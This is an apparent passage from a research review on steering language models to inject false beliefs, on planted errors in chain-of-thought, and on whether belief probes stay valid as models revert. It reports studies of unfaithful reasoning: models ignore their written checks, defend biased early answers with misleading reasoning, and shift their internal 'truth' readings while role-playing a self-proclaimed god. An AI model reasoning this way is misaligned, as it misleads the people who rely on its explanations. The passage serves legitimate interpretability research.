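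Nobody knows how often the models in the topic experiment recovered silently, meaning that they gradually improved without an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for this and compared its ratings with a person's on 40 answers. Where the judge gave at least 8 out of 10, the person gave 3.3 on average. Some of the supposed recoveries had never gone off topic, and others were written entirely in a foreign language, so the researchers dropped this judge from their main results. Silent recovery may be easier to measure for a factual belief, because a grader can check which sport each sentence assigns to Messi instead of rating relevance.

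The 3.8 per cent figure is also a poor guide to reasoning models, which McKenzie and colleagues did not test. Reasoning models often recheck their work, which gives them more chances to drop a false belief, but they also write "wait" without steering. A similar experiment would therefore have to compare restarts with and without steering, and then check whether the steered belief had changed.

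## Errors in the written reasoning and how models correct them

Researchers can study the influence of a false sentence in a model's written reasoning by editing the text and leaving the model's activations alone. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it, then checked how the answers changed. According to Cox and colleagues' account of this work, larger models sometimes ignored their own reasoning when giving the final answer.

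### Removing and replacing the reasoning

Cox and colleagues ran two such tests on the five instruction-tuned models they also steered. For each model and task, they took 50 responses that had ended in the right answer. In the removal test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, added "So the best answer is:" and let the model finish the sentence. In the replacement test, GPT-5 rewrote the model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. The edits were small, such as a negation or a swapped word, and the new reasoning never stated the answer, so the model could still recover.

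The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, first after removal and then after replacement.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 4 / 52 | 2 / 70 | 14 / 62 | 10 / 78 | 6 / 78 |
| Logical deduction | 2 / 40 | 20 / 38 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 30 | 10 / 36 |
| Social acceptability | 2 / 10 | 0 / 18 | 2 / 12 | 0 / 38 | 0 / 14 |
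| Sports | 10 / 28 | 52 / 54 | 32 / 16 | 16 / 38 | 10 / 42 |

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it changed 52 to 78 per cent of answers on anachronisms and 10 to 38 per cent on social acceptability. Each figure comes from only 50 responses, so those near 50 per cent could easily be off by ten points. Word choice was also partly random, so a few answers would probably have changed without any edit.

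Both exceptions in the removal test come from the sports questions, the task that produced the Messi example. Gemma 2 9B changed about half of its answers when its reasoning was removed, and barely more when it was given wrong reasoning. On these questions, the model apparently needed to write down facts such as which sport a player plays. Removing the reasoning changed few answers on logical deduction, which is more surprising because reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's score on that task by 24 points. But the prompt still contained four worked examples with full reasoning, which probably made it easier for the model to answer without writing any.

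A model can form an answer early and still change it, because the final token draws on several sources at once. When the written reasoning is removed, the model has only the question and the leaning it formed while reading the prompt. If it gives the same answer as before, that leaning was sufficient. When the reasoning is replaced with contrary text, attention brings both the leaning and the text to the point where the model answers, and the text may outweigh the leaning, as it can in the toy model described earlier. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model may give it up when the text argues against it.

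How accurately a probe predicts the model's early answer is a poor guide to whether that answer will survive wrong reasoning. The probes were almost perfect on both anachronisms and social acceptability, yet wrong reasoning overturned far more answers about anachronisms. This may be because an anachronism usually depends on a single fact, such as when a device was invented, and changing one word can reverse that fact, whereas the acceptability of "keeping things clean" hardly depends on any fact that the reasoning could misstate.

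### One wrong step

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests a smaller change, closer to what happens when steering makes a model write one false sentence. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In a math problem, "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" might become "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12". In a multiple-choice question, the altered step might be a claim that a wrong option is clearly right.

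The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with each model's normal accuracy in brackets. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks. The first two models are instruction-tuned and the third is a reasoning model.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
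| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

The two instruction-tuned models followed planted errors more often on tasks they found harder. The same pattern appears within MMLU, where all questions have the same format. Gemma followed the error in 7.5 per cent of cases in high-school psychology, where it normally scores 93 per cent, and in 52 per cent of cases in college mathematics, where it normally scores 36 per cent. A model relies more on the written steps, including the altered one, when it has trouble working out the answer from the question alone.

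On sports plausibility, a BIG-Bench Hard task, the researchers report that Gemma ended with a wrong answer in 85 per cent of 228 continuations. By the argument above, a false claim about Messi's sport should rarely survive, since few facts are better known. The rate is also higher than the 54 per cent that Cox and colleagues found in the same model after changing its reasoning throughout. Part of the difference may be because some of the planted steps stated the wrong answer outright, which Cox and colleagues did not allow.

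Scoring mistakes probably also explain part of the higher rate at which errors spread in BIG-Bench Hard. Two annotators checked a sample of its answers that had been scored as wrong and found that 40 per cent were recoveries. The automatic scoring failed on tasks whose answers are words or letters, which include the sports questions. In a small random sample, the annotators found that errors spread in 24 per cent of BIG-Bench Hard continuations, compared with 44 per cent under the original labels. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15 and 0 per cent, so the three benchmarks keep the same order, but the differences between them are smaller.

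The comparison between collections has another weakness, because the original experiment altered numbers in GSM8K and planted false statements everywhere else. The researchers therefore tried both kinds of error on Gemma with an easy and a hard arithmetic task:

| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number | 3.9% wrong | 64.5% wrong |
| False statement | 6.5% wrong | 18.6% wrong |

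Both kinds of error, altered numbers and false statements, spread more on the harder task. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8 per cent. On multistep arithmetic, however, altered numbers spread 46 points more than false statements. An altered number enters the next calculation, while a sentence that asserts a wrong result may go unused. On two logic and counting tasks, altered numbers spread slightly less than false statements. Planted errors therefore seem to spread most when the model is struggling and the next step needs the wrong item. The size of the error hardly mattered. Adding one to a number in the multistep problems led to 68 per cent wrong answers, about as many as more than doubling it.

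Models did not recover from errors more often when they had more steps left to write, even though a longer continuation gave them more chances to notice the error. With one or two steps left, 20 per cent of continuations ended wrong, compared with 41 per cent with nine or more left. Errors planted a quarter of the way through the reasoning spread in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for errors planted three quarters of the way through. An early error has fewer correct steps before it and more steps after it that can build on it. However, these averages mix different tasks, and the effect of position is not consistent when the number of remaining steps is held constant. Still, they are evidence against the idea that an instruction-tuned model will drop a false belief if it writes for long enough.

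### How the models recovered

It is much harder to say how the models got back to the right answer, because the result depends on the instructions given to the automatic grader. The researchers tried four versions on the 15,336 Gemma continuations without a wrong answer, and the share graded as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 per cent. Even with the original version, which people found applied the self-correction label too readily, only 1.6 per cent of the GSM8K continuations were graded as self-corrections. So on easy math, the models usually calculated correctly without mentioning the wrong calculation.

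The researchers also tested whether activations around the planted error could be used to predict its effect. They recorded the residual stream in all 42 layers of Gemma before, at and after the altered step, and trained classifiers to predict the outcomes. The best classifier was 79 per cent accurate at predicting whether the model would ignore the error, 12 points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Another was 86 per cent accurate at predicting whether the error would spread.

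These figures depend heavily on the labels. With an earlier set of labels, a classifier distinguished all three outcomes with 99.9 per cent accuracy, but it had mostly learned to recognize which type of error the researchers had planted. With better labels, accuracy fell to 75 per cent. When checked against 198 labels assigned by a person, the classifier for ignored errors scored 67 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing "ignored".

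Steering Gemma along the direction that predicted spreading errors did not help it recover from more errors than steering along random directions did, and it did not make Gemma follow any errors it would otherwise have ignored. Steering along eight directions at once changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases in which the error had spread. The activations therefore contain some information about whether a model will recover, but steering them is at most a weak way to make it recover.

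### A reasoning model with errors in its final solution

The reasoning model in the same study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, followed far fewer errors than the other two models, even though it normally scored lower on most of the tasks. This is the best direct evidence in these experiments that reasoning models recover more easily from a false sentence, but the researchers planted the errors only in the numbered solution that follows the long chain of thought. If the chain of thought remained in the input, as it normally would, the model could have found the right answer there and copied it. A false sentence on the first line of the chain of thought would be a harder test.

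The sample is also unusual because it includes only the 535 or so questions that the model answered correctly in at least four steps. The model's normal accuracy on GSM8K was 38.5 per cent, well below the roughly 85 per cent DeepSeek reports, probably because the researchers always had it choose the most likely next token. They credit the low error rates to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek's distilled models learned by imitating reasoning written by the larger R1 model, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, so any checking habit came mostly from imitation.

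### What makes a model backtrack

Reasoning models abandon one approach and try another more often than other models do. This is called backtracking, and researchers have found a direction in the models' activations that affects it. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the sentences in 500 chains of thought from distilled DeepSeek models, with backtracking as one of the labels. They computed the direction by averaging the activations over the backtracking passages, including the token just before each one, and subtracting the average over the whole collection.

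On 50 new tasks, adding the resulting vector made three distilled models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Because the vector was computed partly from the token before each passage, it may capture part of the decision to change approach as well as the words that express it. Venhoff and colleagues measured only how often the models backtracked. More backtracking need not lead to more correct answers, because a model can also abandon a correct approach.

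To correct itself reliably, a model would also need some indication of which answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a signal in six reasoning models. They split each chain of thought wherever cues such as "wait" and "alternatively" suggested a new attempt, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the answer in each part as right or wrong. They then trained a small classifier to predict these marks from the activation at the last token of each part.

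In the distilled Llama 8B, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.84 on three math collections and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The largest distilled Qwen model exceeded 0.9 on competition problems. When the distilled Llama was only a tenth of the way through an attempt, before it had written the answer, a classifier could already predict with 65 per cent accuracy whether the answer would be right, compared with 79 per cent at best. Part of this early signal could reflect the difficulty of the question rather than a judgment about the answer, since hard questions may look different from easy ones.

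The models did not make full use of this information and often kept checking after their activations indicated that they had finished. Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the classifier was confident enough in an answer, which saved up to 24 per cent of the tokens without reducing accuracy. The signal was weaker in an unsteered Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning training, which may mean that training on long chains of thought strengthens it. The comparison isn't quite even, because the ordinary model gave one answer per problem and the reasoning model gave several.

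Yang and Jia's probes, by contrast, often missed wrong answers that the model could refute, but the probes had been trained on unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers also did worse on unfamiliar material. When trained on math and tested on logic puzzles, they had an AUC of only 0.56 to 0.63 in the distilled Llama. A signal that detects arithmetic errors may therefore do little to detect a false claim about Messi.

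### Whether the checks affect the answer

A visible check can look like self-correction and have no influence on the result. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the influence of each sentence by slightly altering its numbers and observing how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. Sentences without numbers they simply removed. They made the comparison twice, once with the earlier reasoning intact and once with its numbers altered too, and averaged the two changes:

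score = ½ (|*N*| + |*S*|)

*N* is the change in the answer's probability when the sentence is altered and the earlier reasoning is intact. It shows whether the answer depends on the sentence. *S* is the same change when the earlier reasoning contains errors, and shows whether the sentence can lead the model to the answer without that support. As an invented example, suppose that altering a check lowers the probability of the answer from 0.98 to 0.96 after intact reasoning, and from 0.50 to 0.10 after faulty reasoning. The score is the average of 0.02 and 0.40, or 0.21. *N* alone would make the check look useless, although it is valuable when the earlier reasoning contains errors.

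Many sentences score close to zero on both. On competition-style math problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B and over 30 per cent of those by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, scored at most 0.005. By this measure, the earlier claim by Zhao and colleagues that the majority of steps are "decorative" holds for some models but not others. In one response, a model calculates the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, writes "Wait", recalculates it more precisely and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of that check scored below 0.005.

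A low score can have two causes. The model may be ignoring a correct check and repeating an earlier mistake, or it may be able to find the answer from the question regardless of the check. The second is harmless and resembles the way Gemma ignored planted errors in easy math. The first is worrying for a steered belief, because the model could write "Messi plays football" as part of a check and still answer as if he played basketball.

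Zhao and colleagues studied math responses in which a model gave the wrong answer even though its reasoning contained a correct check. To get these cases, they altered the numbers in the earlier reasoning, left the check in place and selected the responses with wrong answers. They then steered the check's tokens along a direction that separates influential sentences from those with an influence score of zero. At the best layer, this led the model to the right answer in about 51 per cent of the cases without changing the check's text. Because the researchers selected only failures, the experiment does not measure how often models fail to use a correct check.

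To make models disregard a planted error, they subtracted the vector at the error's tokens. Models that the error had misled recovered in 35 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the problems, but random vectors of the same length produced recovery in 21 to 77 per cent. On one collection of problems, the distilled Llama recovered in 54 per cent of cases with the real vector and 48 per cent with a random one. Much of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the activations in any direction, as it did when Yang and Jia steered near mistakes in worked solutions. These figures are also the best results from any layer, which tends to raise them for every vector, including the random ones.

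### Early leanings and later reasoning

A model's initial leaning toward an answer can also shape the reasoning it writes afterward, including its checks. Cox and colleagues cite experiments in which Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and then swapped X and Y. The models had systematic biases toward "yes" or "no" and wrote reasoning that justified whichever answer they leaned toward. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models nudged toward an answer by a biased prompt defended it with convincing but misleading reasoning. This resembles confirmation bias in people, although the experiments don't show why the reasoning favored the early answer.

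This bias can be useful. Cox and colleagues argue that a model with a well-founded early answer may do better to return to it than to follow a mistake in its later reasoning. Working everything out again is unnecessary when the answer is already clear, and one bad step is weak evidence against it. The same bias is harmful when the early answer is false, because the model then keeps that answer despite correct reasoning that contradicts it.

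An early leaning can therefore either undo an injected belief or preserve it, depending on when the steering takes place. If a false sentence appears halfway through the reasoning and the model's original leaning is intact, the bias makes the model more likely to return to its original belief. If the steering changes the leaning at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning begins, the bias favors the injected belief, and the model may explain away later facts about Messi's football career. Planted-error experiments test only the first situation because they start from questions that the model has answered correctly, where its early leaning usually favors the truth.

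### What planted text leaves out

A planted sentence has the right words but lacks the altered cache entries that steering leaves behind. In another test, Zhao and colleagues kept the words the same and added their vector at the tokens of planted errors that a model had ignored. Depending on the model and the problems, 14 to 60 per cent of the right answers became wrong, compared with 2 to 22 per cent for random vectors. Attention to the steered tokens rose by 193 per cent on average. So a sentence that a model would normally ignore can determine its answer when the activations behind it are different. The vector was designed to have this effect and a belief vector might not have it, but text edits alone cannot rule out that it would.

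Like Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread", this result suggests that recovery from planted errors may overstate recovery from steering. However, some text edits are harder to recover from than steering, because a planted step can assert a wrong answer with complete confidence, whereas a steered model may write something vaguer that is easier to abandon. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B treated such assertions as final and wrote nothing more in nearly 98 per cent of continuations, so it had no chance to recover.

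A 2026 study of refusal found that reasoning written under steering keeps part of its effect after the steering stops, so the words carry some of the influence by themselves. The clean-cache test described earlier would show how much influence the words keep for a factual belief, but none of the planted-error experiments included it.

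## What reversion says about belief probes

Suppose a researcher steers a model along a belief probe's direction. The model writes that Messi is a basketball player, but a few sentences later it calls him a footballer again. The researcher might conclude that the probe never read the model's real belief, because a real change of belief would have lasted.

That conclusion assumes that beliefs, once changed, stay changed. Steering temporarily changes the activations but not the weights, so the model can retrieve the original fact whenever it mentions Messi again. A probe could accurately read the model's belief at one token even if the belief is different a paragraph later. Reversion is evidence against the probe only if it would be less likely with a good probe than with a bad one.

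### Why a steered model might revert

Only one of the four main explanations for reversion counts against the probe, namely that the model may not use the direction at all. The probe would then be detecting something that only accompanies the belief. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* gives a likely example, since its probes predicted fairly well whether Gemma would follow a planted error, but steering along the same directions had little effect. It calls such directions "readouts rather than controls", but limits this conclusion to adding vectors at the layers it tested.

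Alternatively, the model may use the direction but give more weight to its stored knowledge. In that case, steered beliefs about obscure people should last longer than steered beliefs about Messi, and a stronger vector should delay the reversion.

Fine-tuning is a useful comparison because, unlike steering, it changes the model's stored knowledge. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on documents written as if a false claim were true. They then told it to look for contradictions with other facts it knew, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. Across six false facts, longer reasoning made almost no difference to how often the model kept the implanted belief. In one case, it noted that the usual recommendation for baking cakes is 350°F and still settled on 450°F. Long reasoning therefore doesn't remove a false belief by itself, which makes stored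 knowledge a more plausible cause of reversion after steering. The comparison is loose, since training on tens of thousands of documents changes a model far more than adding one vector does. Belief in blatantly false facts was also fragile even after fine-tuning. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

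The model may also reason from the injected belief until a written check corrects it. Probe readings could help to show this if they change when the check is written. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to track the expected answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, through their chains of thought. Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probe reading also shifted a lot, but within a response the shift did not consistently coincide with the backtracking. A "wait" near the point of reversion is therefore weak evidence that the check caused the reversion. If the reading had already returned to normal before the "wait", the check came too late to be the cause.

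Finally, the researcher may have steered too weakly or in the wrong place. When Cheng and colleagues steered reasoning models along their confidence direction, the effect on backtracking peaked in the middle layers and then declined, while the effect on stated confidence stayed high in later layers. A researcher who steered only the last layers and measured only backtracking could have wrongly concluded that confidence has little effect on it.

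Cheng and colleagues also built a commitment vector from the difference between a model's final proposed answer and the earlier proposals it later questioned. The table shows the gap between steering up and steering down for each vector, using the best vector and layer for each measure.

| Model | Vector | Gap in probability of backtracking (percentage points) | Gap in stated confidence (scale of 0 to 9) |
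|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 55.6 | 1.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 58.5 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | 64.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 64.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | Commitment | 81.4 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | Confidence | 74.4 | 6.1 |

Both vectors pass a causal test based on backtracking, but only the confidence vector has a large effect on the ratings. So whether a model "uses" a direction depends on which output is measured. A direction for Messi's sport could likewise affect the next sentence but not the final answer.

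### Scores that move by construction

To choose between these explanations, a researcher needs to know whether the injected belief is still present later in the answer. A probe reading at the steered layer and token cannot show this, because the vector adds α(*w*·*v*) to the probe's score there even if no later layer uses the vector.

Steering at every position adds the same term to the probe's score at each token. As an invented example, suppose that a positive score means "Messi plays basketball", the unsteered score is −4 and the vector adds 10. The first steered score is 6. The model then writes several true sentences about Messi's football career, which lower the unsteered part to −9. The steered score is now 1, which still indicates basketball, although the text has moved the model further from that belief than it was before steering.

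Subtracting the 10 gives −9 again. Steering alters the cache only above the steered layer, so this is exactly what an unsteered model would score on the same text. The corrected score is therefore of limited use, because it measures the effect of the words but excludes any effect of the vector in the cache or in higher layers.

A reading from a higher layer does include those effects. But each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so part of the steering vector may remain, and a probe with a similar direction will pick it up. Readings from tokens written after steering stops are better, although attention can copy some of the vector to those tokens too. The researcher can run the same text through the unsteered model and compare the readings. If they match, the text accounts for the whole score. If they differ, the altered cache contributes something, which could be a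 belief the model has formed or just a copy of the vector.

The choice of token also matters. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes reading one token at a time performed close to chance throughout the reasoning. They suggest that no single token reliably holds the expected answer at an arbitrary point in a long chain of thought. A normal reading at some later token may therefore mean only that the token contains no information about Messi's sport. Their solution was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and pools them. In its simplest form, the score at token *t* is

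*s*ₜ = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ (*w*·*h*ⱼ)

where *p*ⱼ is the weight on token *j*. This would bring the original problem back in a steering experiment. If the researcher has steered token *k*, every later score contains *p*ₖα(*w*·*v*), so the probe has to leave out the steered tokens.

Another option is to interrupt the model's reasoning and have it answer immediately. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) does this after each step of a chain of thought to find the step at which the final answer becomes fixed. Every step needs its own run, which takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a probe to predict the result. One of their rules treats the answer as final only after the probe predicts that it is fixed for several consecutive steps. A similar rule for reversion would avoid counting a single stray sentence about football as a return to the original belief.

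### Combining the reading with the answer

The later probe reading and the final answer are more informative together than separately. In the table, the probe reads a relevant token at a layer above the steered one, after steering has stopped.

| Later probe reading | Original answer | Steered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to normal | Reversion. This fits a good probe, but also a push that never affected the belief. | The probe missed whatever changed the answer, such as a bias towards one option or a belief that lies along other directions. |
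| Still shifted | Evidence against the probe, because the model answers as if the shift did not matter. Stored knowledge may also have outweighed it. | Persistence. This fits a good probe, but the written text could have shifted both the reading and the answer. |

The result in the upper left cell, which prompts the tempting argument, is weak evidence about the probe. Its interpretation depends on what the model wrote before it reverted. If the model wrote a false premise and reasoned from it before returning to football, steering had some effect on the reasoning. If the text was normal from the first sentence, steering may never have injected a belief. This second possibility makes it hard to interpret the result for GPT-OSS 20B, which kept its original answers about anachronisms even though a probe had predicted them well.

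If the steering vector was still active during the answer, the simplest explanation for the upper right cell is that the vector biased the answer directly. Stopping the steering before the answer phrase rules this out. If the answer is still wrong and the probe still reads normal, the probe doesn't capture everything the answer depends on.

The lower left cell is the most damaging for the probe, but gradually increasing the steering strength can help show whether the model doesn't use the direction or whether stored knowledge outweighs it. If the answers eventually flip much more often than with the orthogonal baseline, the direction has some influence, and stored knowledge probably outweighed it at lower strengths. If they never do, the case against the probe is stronger, at least for that layer and that question. Testing the same vector on facts the model has learned only weakly would provide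 further evidence.

### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a single reversion should change a researcher's opinion. In odds form, it is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the model does not use the direction ÷ probability of the result if it does)

Suppose that reversion has a probability of 0.9 if the model does not use the probe's direction and 0.6 if it does. All the numbers in this example are invented. The second probability is high because stored knowledge and written checks often restore the original belief even when the model uses the direction. Observing reversion multiplies the odds that the model does not use the direction by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. A researcher who began with even odds should now think it 60 per cent likely that the model does not use the direction. A researcher who began 80 per cent confident that the model uses it should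 still be about 73 per cent confident.

Repeating the experiment on the same prompt may add little evidence, because if the vector was too weak in one answer, it was probably too weak in the others. Ten reversions could then be worth little more than one, whereas ten independent reversions would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Testing other facts, layers and strengths gives more independent evidence.

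A later probe reading helps more, because it divides the reversions into two groups:

| Result | Probability if the model uses the direction | Probability if it does not | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer, reading returned | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.1 to 1 against the probe |
| Original answer, reading still shifted | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 to 1 against the probe |
| Steered answer | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 to 1 for the probe |

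The first two rows add up to the original 0.6 and 0.9. A reversion is strong evidence against the probe if the reading stays shifted, but almost no evidence if the reading also returns. The exact ratios depend on the invented numbers, but the reading can be informative even when the answer alone is not.

### Persistence is not proof either

In the last row of the table, a steered answer favors the probe by 4 to 1. That ratio holds only if the written text, or a push on the answer word, rarely produces a steered answer without changing the belief. If this happens often, the probability of a steered answer from an unused direction might be 0.30, and the ratio would fall to about 1.3 to 1.

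There are good reasons to think they are common. Slocum and colleagues found that their fine-tuned reasoning model rarely reversed a belief it had settled on early in its chain of thought, whether the belief was true or false. Cox and colleagues accept that a direction must both predict and influence an answer to represent it, but that doing both is not sufficient.

The clean-cache test described earlier is a useful control. If the belief lasts just as long when an unsteered model continues from the same text, its persistence after steering is not evidence for the probe.

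### Whether a probe keeps its meaning

These tests also depend on a probe score meaning the same thing late in an answer as it did at the start. But text can change a probe's score without any steering. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding a premise before a statement changed a probe's output for that statement. It also found that truth probes generalize much worse when a statement takes a few steps of computation to check. A chain of thought contains many premises and computations, so a probe trained on short, isolated facts may be unreliable there.

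When a premise shifts a probe's output, the probe may be correctly measuring what is true given the text so far. If Messi were a basketball player, for example, it would be true that he shoots free throws. This could explain a puzzling result from Slocum and colleagues. When they put false claims in a model's prompt, standard truth probes rated most of the claims as true, except the most blatant falsehoods, yet the model often abandoned the same claims under pressure.

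Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different method and got the opposite result for claims in a prompt. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle layers into words, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. A false claim in the prompt raised this measure well above its normal level in an ordinary Qwen3-8B, but not in a version they had trained to treat such claims as facts. The two studies used different models and claims, so they don't contradict each other directly, but they show that one probe's result may not be enough.

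The lens would suit a steering experiment because its word list does not come from the steering vector. If "false" became more prominent while a steered model was writing that Messi plays basketball, the model would probably be representing the claim as false. Sutradhar and Roger also warn that training a model against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. Researchers create a milder version of this problem when they choose the steering strength that most changes their probe's output.

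Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested directly whether a probe's readings hold up over a long context. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B, pairing each question with both its right and its wrong answer. Some of the training prompts declared an "opposite day", on which the model should give wrong answers. This was meant to make the probe track facts and not merely the answer the model was expected to give. They summarized its readings with a margin:

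margin = Σ [φ(*q*, right answer) − φ(*q*, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question *q*, and the sum runs over all questions. A positive margin means the probe generally rates the right answers as more factual.

The researchers then gave the model a prewritten conversation in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the margin had turned negative for questions about chakras but had changed little for general science questions. The model's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 78 to 0 per cent on the chakra questions but only from 99 to 95 per cent on the science questions.

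So the probe stopped tracking the truth about chakras but still matched what the model would say. On a thin notion of belief, this could count as a success. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe it as role-play, partly because the probe's readings swung back and forth when the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious. Clearly fictional science-fiction stories affected the readings much less. The experiments do not show whether a chain of thought is more like a story or a conversation with a user.

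In one variation, which closely resembles announced self-correction, the researchers added a final exchange where the user asks the model to review its responses and the model criticizes what it said about chakras. The margin moved back considerably but did not become clearly positive again, so a written correction can come with only a partial return in the probe reading. Because the probe read the model's activations after each answer, the experiment could not show whether the answers depended on what the probe detected.

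A separate steering test raises a more serious problem for experiments on reversion. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer. With no earlier conversation, steering along it made the model more inclined to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more inclined to answer "no". The effect did not reverse for questions about consciousness. But if it did reverse during a long chain of thought, steering at every position could itself cause the apparent reversion, because the vector that first pushed the model towards "basketball" would later push it back towards "football". Applying the vector only near the end of an otherwise unsteered answer would show whether it still pushed the model towards "basketball".

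The margin could also help with the offset that steering adds to a probe's score. Suppose a researcher pauses the reasoning, asks whether Messi plays basketball, and scores both "yes" and "no" while steering each answer token equally. At the steered layer, the vector adds α(*w*·*v*) to both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels it, and any remaining change comes from the text. In higher layers, a change in the margin beyond what the text causes would mean that the model treats the two answers differently because of the vector. The researcher could not tell this from a single raised score.
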